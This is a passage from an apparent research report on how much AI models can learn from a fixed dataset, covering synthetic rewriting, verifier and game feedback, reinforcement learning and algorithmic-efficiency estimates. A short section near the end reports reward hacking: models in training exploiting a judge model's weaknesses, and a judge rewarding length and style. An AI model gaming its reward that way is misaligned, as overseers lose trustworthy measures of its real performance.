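Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used the same 200-million-token setting as in their 2025 work on weight decay and ensembles. They therefore had a strong baseline, a well-regularised 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.55 nats. Adding 32 Wikipedia-style rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, which corresponds to a data efficiency multiplier of 1.48.

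Joining the same rewrites into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the multiplier to 1.64. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. The team suggests that working out a detailed document from its summaries is harder than the reverse and teaches more, as with the chess records that gave the final board before the moves. Another method cut each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised the multiplier to 1.80.

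The generator in all these runs was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the student had. Kim and colleagues argue that the students were not just copying a stronger model, because a student five times larger gained more from the rewrites, although it needed the help less. This is some evidence for their view, but a larger student may also be better at picking up outside information. They also found that rewriting lowered the limiting loss of an ensemble by at least 0.12 nats, while self-distillation did not lower it. The rewrites therefore added something that averaging models trained on the real text could not, and some of it may be outside information.

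### How much synthetic text to mix in

Text made by outside generators works best as a supplement. The scaling-law study *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the best share of high-quality rephrased web text in the training data was consistently about 30%. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For newly written textbook-style material, it was often under 5% in the smaller experiments.

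These figures exclude the computation needed to write the synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues add 4M operations for each rewritten token to the usual training computation, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriter. As the trained model grows, a rewriter of fixed size needs less computation relative to training. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the best share for general text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in their largest.

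Adding more synthetic text eventually stops helping much. Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* generated questions and answers from web documents and found that the improvement levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. Its generators were also outside models, so this limit reflects their knowledge as well as the documents.

### Teaching a model a small collection of books

Synthetic text can matter most when a dataset mentions each fact only once or twice. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens). They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, without access to the texts during the test. Training on the original texts was not very effective.

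EntiGraph has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a book, then write about how each pair or group of three is related in that book. A list of 30 items gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a short book can yield a lot of text. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, 350 for every original token. Training on them raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, and accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. The total gain was 80% of the gain from letting the model consult the books during the test.

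The generator was GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model than the student, so outside information may have helped here too. Kotha and colleagues removed this difference by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student, on the same collection of books. Training on the original text improved accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, while training for the same number of tokens on the model's own rewrites improved it by 16.6 points. Accuracy was still rising after hundreds of rewrites of each text.

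This comes close to a strict test if the dataset includes everything that Llama had already read as well as the books. The generator knew nothing that the student did not, and the rewrites still let the student learn much more from the books. (The runs also included some separate instruction data, to stop the model from forgetting how to follow instructions.)

The two teams disagree about plain rephrasing. In the 2024 experiments, further paraphrases quickly became less useful, which led that team to invent EntiGraph. Part of the difference may be scale. That rephrasing run ended at 38 million tokens, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), while Kotha and colleagues went up to 840 million. Kotha and colleagues also used several styles of rewriting, including questions and answers.

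Kotha and colleagues' method did not work everywhere. When they trained the model on *Gray's Anatomy* and gave it a general anatomy test, training on the original text raised its score by at most 1.5 points, and training on the rewrites by at most 3.0. Letting the model look up passages during the test added 12.6 points, so the book contained useful information that the model had not learned from either kind of training. They suggest that rewriting works better when the questions are about the specific documents.

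Better generators also made little difference. For an 8-billion-parameter student, replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one added only 1.2 points, and training the generator on the books first did not help. This suggests most of the gain in this experiment did not come from the generator's knowledge. It also means a model could not keep improving just by using ever better versions of itself to rephrase the same books.

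### Generators trained on the same text

The most informative experiments train the generator from scratch on the fixed dataset. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model first trains on the real documents in the ordinary way. A program then finds pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and code that implements it, and the model trains further to write the second document in each pair from the first. Finally, the model writes new documents from real ones, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

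The researchers compared this with repeating the real text 20 times and with training on mostly fresh text, using the same total number of training tokens each time. The last row of the table gives their held-out loss on web text, converted from perplexity.

| | 10 billion real tokens | 50 billion real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Total training tokens, including repeats | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
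| Average accuracy on six tests, real text repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| With synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| With far more fresh text | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Share of the fresh-text gain in accuracy | 42% | 48% |
| Share of the fresh-text gain in held-out loss | 50% | about 16% |

At both scales, the synthetic text gave nearly half the accuracy gain that fresh text would have given. At the larger scale, however, it lowered held-out loss by only about 0.004 nats. There was little room for improvement, since even fresh text lowered the loss by only 0.027 nats.

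This is nearly a strict test, because all the text that the generator learned to imitate came from the dataset. However, the program that pairs documents compares numerical summaries of their meaning. If the model that makes these summaries learned from other text, some outside information entered through the choice of pairs.

Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026, with 5 billion tokens of educational web text and models of four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the text, then used it to rewrite the documents as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. Each run's computation budget included the rewriting but not the training of the rewriter.

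At every size, the best mixture of real and rewritten text beat the best run on real text alone. With the largest budget, enough for 24 passes over the real text, the 3-billion-parameter model overfitted badly without rewrites and finished at 1.512 bits per byte. Its best saved version, from earlier in the run, scored 1.241. The best mixture, which was 71% synthetic, finished at about 1.165. By the study's accounting, that run made fewer than five passes over the real text, and the rest of its training data was about 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

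The rewriters were not especially good. When other language models compared their output with SmolLM2's, the best rewriter had an expected win rate of only 39%. The rewrites helped the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code at every budget, but on questions and answers they hurt it until the budget exceeded six passes.

The rewriters did receive a little outside information. A model trained only on web pages can't follow an instruction to rewrite one, so Roberts and colleagues gave each rewriter 7 million tokens of examples written by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. These examples were only 0.14% of the size of the real data, but a small amount can matter. When they instead prepared the 1-billion-parameter rewriter with SmolLM2's longer instruction-training procedure, the students' loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Text from programming languages and RedPajama,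 a mixed web collection, accounted for 80% of that drop. A separate run that added the 7 million tokens directly to the real text would help show how much they contributed.

A bigger concern for both studies is that the repeated-text baseline may have been too weak. Roberts and colleagues' runs on real text began to overfit after three passes, while Kim and colleagues' 2025 models, with tuned weight decay, benefited from many more. Roberts and colleagues tuned their settings on a small model and scaled them up by formula, and the 2025 bootstrapping study used one set of settings throughout. Strong regularisation removed most of diffusion's apparent advantage, and it might also remove part of the advantage of rewriting. The megadocument experiments used a well-regularised baseline, but their generator was not trained solely on the dataset. The best test of how much rewriting adds would combine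 a strong baseline with a generator trained only on the dataset.

### Why rewritten text can help

The simplest explanation is that models learn a fact better from many different statements of it. A model that reads "the tower at Aldham is 35 metres tall" may learn to complete that sentence but fail to answer which tower is 35 metres tall. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this weakness, called the reversal curse, and evidence that models need hundreds or thousands of varied presentations to learn a fact well. A rewrite that puts the height first adds no information about the tower, but it gives the model practice in getting from the height to the tower. This explanation fits the experiments with books, where rewrites helped most on questions about the documents themselves.

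Synthetic text can also state consequences that the dataset only implies. A passage about how two characters are related may combine facts from different chapters. The generator infers the connection once and writes it down, so the student can learn it directly. Rewording alone may not be enough. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, rewording single facts barely helped with questions that combined two of them, but writing out the intermediate fact helped a lot.

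The bootstrapping method draws on connections between documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as independent of the rest, but two documents may share an underlying subject c. In Yang and colleagues' explanation, a generator that writes document d₂ from document d₁ has to infer that subject first:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁)

The model's output then passes on what the model has learned about which subjects lead to which kinds of text. The examples are consistent with this, since the new documents usually keep the subject of the original but change its form and argument. They do not show that the model represents subjects in this way.

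Rewriting can also act as regularisation. The blogger dblalock gives the example of adding noisy copies of the data to a linear regression. Suppose a model predicts y as w·x, and each copy adds random noise ε, with variance s² in each direction, to the input. The expected squared error is

E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = (y − w·x)² + s²|w|²

The last term penalises large parameters, as weight decay does, so the noise can improve the model even though it contains no information about the world. Similarly, rewriting a document changes its accidental details but keeps most of its meaning.

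Regularisation explains some of the gain in the megadocument experiments, but probably not all of it. Joining the rewrites into long documents let the models take 32 passes over the real text before overfitting, instead of 16, and most of the growing advantage over separate rewrites came from this longer training. When Kim and colleagues gave both methods the settings that suited separate rewrites, the long documents still did better, but their lead no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

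None of these mechanisms can supply a fact that can't be inferred from the dataset, and a generator may invent one. In the bootstrapping study, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents at the smaller scale and 8.7% at the larger, compared with 1.8% of real ones. One generated document called the baristas at a San Diego café amazing, although the original forum post had complained about them. Training on real text alongside the synthetic text limits the damage, but the student gets no reliable signal of which version is true. dblalock argues that the key to useful synthetic data is therefore a filter that discards bad samples, which works best when the samples can be tested, for example by running a generated program.

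## Feedback from games, proof checkers and tests

Running a generated program can reveal errors that a model trained on the program would otherwise copy. Proof checkers can do the same for proofs, and game results can for moves. This feedback is an outside signal when neither the dataset nor the model's own outputs determine it. A developer who uses such a signal keeps the dataset fixed only in the loose sense.

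### How much an outside signal can add

The data processing inequality limits a model to the information its dataset holds about the world. Li and colleagues extend it to training with a signal S. The model Z now depends on the dataset D, the signal and some random choices, so the chain becomes X → (D, S) → Z and the theorem gives I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D, S). The chain rule splits the right-hand side in two:

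I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term measures how much the signal reveals about the world to someone who already has the dataset. In the village example, the traveller's sentence provided 0.368 of the 0.693 nats needed to determine whether there is a well. A surveyor who visits the village and always reports correctly would add the other 0.325, while a second copy of the traveller's sentence would add nothing.

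The same reasoning applies when a model trains on its own output over several rounds. If the model in round t is Z_t, and the next one learns only from its output and the signal, then

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

Without an outside signal, the last term is zero, so the information cannot rise from one round to the next. In practice it falls, as in model collapse. This is why Li and colleagues require such a signal for generated data to help.

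The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether replies met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer of the same replies each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, though its criticisms looked reasonable in every round.

### Generate, check, keep and retrain

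Suppose a model has to factor numbers like 8051, each the product of two primes that are close together. In 20% of its attempts, it uses Fermat's method, which always works on these numbers. In the rest it guesses, and 5% of its guesses are right.

The model writes one solution for each of 1,000 numbers. A short program multiplies the proposed factors and compares the result with the original. It accepts the 200 solutions that use Fermat's method and 40 lucky guesses. The developer throws away the other 760 and trains the model on the 240 that passed. If the model imitates them perfectly, it will use Fermat's method 83% of the time (200/240), and its accuracy will rise from 24% to 84%. After a second round, it will use the method 99% of the time.

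Nobody gave the model a correct factorisation, and the checking program can't factor numbers. The procedure works because multiplying is much easier than factoring and the model was already right some of the time. If the model had never used Fermat's method, the program would have saved only lucky guesses, and retraining would have taught the model to continue guessing.

This procedure is called rejection fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also learn from the failures. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

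A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

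### Learning a game from its rules

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess and shogi. The developers supplied only the rules and a learning algorithm, and the programs became far stronger than any human player. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

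AlphaZero uses a neural network that looks at a position and gives each move a probability p. The network also forecasts the result of the game as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations, guided by the network, and this search produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the rules determine the result, z. The network then trains on the positions from the game, with a little weight decay and the loss

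Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first term improves the forecasts, and the second trains the network to immediately choose moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from a better network, so it finds even better moves. Self-play also avoids the problem of every attempt failing. Even if both sides play Go at random, one of them wins, and as the program improves, its opponent improves too.

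### New information or new computation

The rules of chess and the core of a proof checker are both short. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computation could predict all the feedback, so the term I(X; S | D) is zero if the dataset includes the rules. In Shannon's sense, AlphaZero's millions of games added no information beyond the rules.

Finzi and colleagues see this as a reason to use another measure. They argue that AlphaZero clearly learned a great deal, because its network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, even though its rules and algorithm are simple to describe. In their view, computation created this information, and epiplexity can measure it.

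Li and colleagues, in contrast, list proof checkers and program tests among the signals that inject information. This is correct if the information is about the model's own attempts. When a model is right half the time, a verdict of right or wrong carries 0.693 nats for anyone who can't work out the answer. For the factoring model, which has 24% accuracy, it carries 0.55 nats. An unlimited reasoner would learn nothing from the verdict because it could work out the answer itself.

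The two accounts are compatible, but Finzi and colleagues' is more useful for games and proofs, because the strategy comes from generating millions of attempts and working out the results. Finzi and colleagues also conclude that synthetic data should be made with processes that are hard to run backwards, such as multiplying large primes.

Real experiments, unlike games and proofs, can provide information that reasoning alone can't. If a dataset leaves open whether a new compound dissolves in water, it takes a laboratory test to find out. Many signals fall between experimental results and the feedback from games and proofs.

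| Outside signal | Could an unlimited reasoner predict it from the dataset and the rules? | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a chess game | Yes | Consequences of the rules |
| Verdict of a proof checker | Yes | Consequences of the axioms |
| Tests that a programmer wrote for a piece of software | Partly | Consequences of the code, and what the programmer wanted |
| Laboratory measurement | Not if the dataset leaves the result open | New facts about the world |

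An experiment can give a model facts that it couldn't learn from its dataset. A game or a proof checker doesn't add such facts, but it helps the model work out consequences of what the dataset already contains. There may be a very large number of these consequences. For example, web text contains the rules of chess and the axioms of mathematics, which imply far more than any model has worked out.

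Some of those consequences are new to people too. Li and colleagues describe two systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic check selects the best, without retraining. LegoNE found algorithms for a game theory problem with better worst-case guarantees than any that people had designed. SATLUTION produced logic-puzzle solvers that outperformed the human-designed winners of a competition.

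### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities

AlphaZero started from random play, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after training on trillions of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether the extra training teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

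1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so a high k reveals abilities that the model rarely shows. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Reinforcement learning | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
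| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single attempts became almost three times as accurate, but the number of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 and a version with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the original model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

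They suggest that the difference from Go is the number of possible moves. A language model can continue a text in so many ways that, without pretraining, it would almost never solve a problem by chance. Pretraining makes some successes possible, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to the kinds of solution it already favours.

Even if reinforcement learning adds nothing new, these results count against premise 4, that present methods already extract most of the information in a dataset. After pretraining, the model could solve 69% of the problems but solved only 10% on the first try. A better algorithm could in principle close that gap without any new text. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left more than 40 percentage points of the gap.

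*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the largest comparison since then, mostly supports Yue and colleagues. It compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models their developers had started reinforcement learning from. When answer length was tightly limited, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the models finished within the limit. When they had enough room to finish, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of any gain, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

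One of the 20 was a later version of the model from ProRL, which argued in 2025 that long enough reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable. On physics, with answers limited to the length used in its training, the model's whole gain came from finishing within that limit. This weakens ProRL's claim but doesn't settle the question, because Yang tested only physics and mathematics, and eight attempts are too few to show what a model could do in a thousand.

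### Solutions that the original model never found

Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from experiments in which researchers control all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining data showed only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter.

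On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", although its pretraining data contained no combined steps. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but then the gains levelled off. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones, while GRPO made steps less likely if they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

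Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that the starting model rarely solved in 1,024 attempts. It also correctly used one simplification that nobody had demonstrated and training had never required.

However, these problems were hard only because solving them in single steps would exceed the limit on answer length. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved many of them slowly, and Yang would attribute part of the gain to finishing within the limit. The combined steps were still new and correct.

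Both sides of this dispute can be right about the same training run. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for a test to find one. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem in about 35% of attempts. Training has only made steps the model could already take more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

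In this example, the model needs easier problems because it could never have learned from the full problem alone. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns only from such verdicts may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the original model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 42% in pass@128 when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, and no such gains when they were much harder or already familiar.

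In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. A model that sometimes produces complete solutions will become more reliable. One that can carry out every step but never combines them may learn to do so. One that lacks some of the steps probably needs other training first. Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions, f and g, learned through reinforcement learning to compute f(g(x)). In Qu's own tests on three small models, some knew every step but made no progress because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples fixed this.

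Entirely new methods seem harder to learn than new combinations. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model taught both methods was right at least 95% of the time, because it had learned when to use each. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the other method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a mathematics problem needed a new strategy.

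A few examples from a stronger model can help with this. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the worked solutions are a second outside signal, so not all of this gain came from checking answers.

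Reinforcement learning has also extended what a larger model can do on a practical task. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. But the trained model solved 88.2% within 8 attempts, more than the starting model solved within 256.

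Reinforcement learning has mostly made the released models in these studies more reliable. It can also produce new combinations of familiar steps when the training problems are at the right level. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and results could differ for the much larger models that leading developers train.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems, and people write most of them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own problems. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples, and Python checks its answers.

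The model also gets a reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a problem, the reward for proposing that problem is 1 − s, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem that it solves in two attempts out of eight, for example, earns 0.75. As the model improves, it therefore has to propose harder problems to keep earning this reward.

Zhao and colleagues' two main models, each with 7 billion parameters, practised only on code but gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests. On coding and mathematics combined, their method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. *R-Zero* uses two copies of one model, one to set problems and one to solve them.

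These methods use "zero data" only in the last stage of training, since both start from models already trained on a great deal of text. The results are still relevant to a fixed dataset because the gains came mainly from more computation. Python's rules are fixed, and running a short program reveals almost nothing about the world. Since the models improved this much without new text, they had not reached the limit of what their original text could support.

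### Where there is no reliable check

All these methods depend on a check that is hard to fool, and nobody has a program that can tell whether an essay is insightful or advice is wise. Li and colleagues therefore expect progress to be fastest in mathematics, code and formal reasoning, and suggest that better ways of checking answers may matter more than extra data or computation.

Developers often use a second model as the judge instead, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as *What Broke & Why* warns. A judge can also learn the wrong criteria from its training data. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise correct solutions, but all the correct examples happened to come from a model that wrote at length and all the incorrect ones from a model that wrote briefly. The judge learned to reward length and style. Its written reasoning still looked careful, and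 its training score kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test had stopped improving.

Random errors do less harm than a consistent bias. Another judge in Li and colleagues' work scored 1,000 replies 16 times each and gave the same verdict every time on only 24% of them. Training with this judge still worked well. Li and colleagues explain that its random errors tended to cancel out, as independent errors do in a majority vote.

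Exact checks usually measure only a narrow part of quality, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. For example, a program can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain. A model can also get better at its training problems without getting better in general. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs that a computer can prove correct, and it got partial credit for programs that compiled but failed the proof. Its reward on the training problems kept rising after its results on other problems had stopped keeping pace.

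Practice in a field where answers can be checked well can help in related fields. Yang's comparison included 16 models that had each started from a model that already finished nearly all its answers. All 16 became more reliable at physics, although physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems where developers reported the mix. It is much less clear whether practice on mathematics improves a model's fiction or its judgement about politics.

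Reinforcement learning also can't supply missing facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used it to improve models' answers to factual questions. The trained models did much better with few attempts, but their lead over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that they had mainly become better at recalling facts they already knew.

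## What measured gains in algorithmic efficiency show

Most experiments that hold the text fixed are small, with at most a few billion tokens. The historical record covers models of many sizes, and training methods have become thousands of times more efficient since 2012 in their use of computation, the usual measure. A method that saves computation may save no data, so these gains may be weaker evidence against the ceiling argument than they seem.

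### Saving computation and saving data

One training method is more compute-efficient than another if it reaches the same held-out loss with fewer arithmetic operations, and more data-efficient if it reaches that loss with less text. A change in method can improve one kind of efficiency while worsening the other. The table applies the corrected Chinchilla law to a GPT-3-sized model and to a smaller one trained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

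| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's proportions | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 40 billion | 800 billion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.01 |

The smaller model uses 39% less computation but needs 2.7 times as much text. Most estimates of algorithmic progress include savings from training a smaller model on more text, but a developer with only 300 billion tokens could not achieve them. Kim and colleagues' ensembles instead match the standard recipe with much less text but far more computation.

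In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set standard as fast as they can. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes through 82 successive improvements. A run can get faster by needing less text or by processing the same text more quickly, and the time alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

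### An estimate for 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of progress in pretraining. They collected the scores of about 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. They then added the year of publication, Y, to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

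N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how quickly parameters and tokens become more useful. If b were 0.4, for example, a token would be as useful as 1.49 tokens from the year before. Multiplying N_eff by D_eff gives a measure of effective computation. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. But they also found that growth in computation had contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms had.

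The figure of 8 months combines two doubling times, T_N for parameters and T_D for data:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The central estimate is that effective computation doubles every 8.4 months. That would happen if parameters and data each became twice as useful every 16.8 months, but also if parameters became twice as useful every 8.4 months and data never became more useful. The second case would be no evidence against the ceiling argument.

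The formula can also count other kinds of improvement as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth that other inputs don't explain. Here the unexplained part includes anything that improved from year to year apart from the size of the model and the dataset. If developers learned to choose better text, the formula would attribute the resulting gain to algorithms.

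Ho and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to measuring data efficiency. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that most algorithmic progress had made better use of computation, not of data. In video games and simulated physical tasks, Dorner found in 2021 that the amount of practice a program needed had halved every 5 to 18 months. That is fast progress in data efficiency, but these programs influence what data they collect through their actions, which a model with a fixed dataset can't do.

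Andrej Karpathy's 2022 reproduction of a 1989 experiment on handwritten digits is closer to a test of the ceiling argument. Karpathy kept the network at its original size but used a modern loss function, optimiser and regularisation, and the error rate fell by 60%. The 1989 method had therefore left much of the useful information in its data unused, although nobody could have known this from the 1989 results alone.

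### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain by putting older components back into a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. All the changes together reduced computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the benefits of some changes partly overlap.

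At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360. This is the product of three factors:

- 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7 for the change to the Chinchilla proportions
- 2.6 for everything else they included

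The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so this estimate relies on a very long extrapolation, and it is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the gain came from two changes, one of which saves computation by using more text.

The result also makes any single rate of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As computing budgets grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison there is no progress.

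The move to transformers might matter a great deal for a fixed dataset, or very little. Under the Chinchilla law, if a developer always chooses the best model size for the available computation C, the reducible loss falls in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α + β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.178. Raising α, the exponent for model size, from 0.348 to 0.5 would increase it to 0.211, and so would raising β, the exponent for data, from 0.366 to 0.538. These two improvements would look the same in an experiment that measures only computation. For a model of unlimited size trained on a trillion tokens, however, raising α would leave the reducible loss at 0.085 nats, while raising β would cut it to less than 0.001, if the other constants stayed the same.

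### Better methods or better text

Developers have become much better at collecting and filtering text, which can inflate estimates of how much algorithms have improved, such as Ho and colleagues'. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because held-out loss doesn't fairly compare models trained on different text.

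With 10^19 operations per model, the newer datasets reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a better recipe helped about as much on old text as on new.

Better text did more than better methods, which supports part of the ceiling argument's historical case. The gap may be smaller for leading models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, and that much research on architectures mainly made very large training runs possible. Estimates of the gain from data also vary. In the large comparison of datasets that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in computation, though a factor of ten was claimed for the comparison's own new dataset.

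Text can be improved without adding information. Some of the newer datasets draw on far more of the web, which does add information, but others are better because they discard weak pages. A program that selects the best tenth of a fixed collection is part of the algorithm in the strict sense, provided that it learned its selection criteria from that same collection. Patel and Han's factor of 12.0 includes gains from both added information and better selection.

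The 3.7-fold gain came from better training recipes on the same text, but it doesn't show what happens when text runs out. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. The smallest dataset, from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens, so training would stop before the model had gone through all of it once, limited by computation rather than data.

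### Thirty per cent fewer tokens
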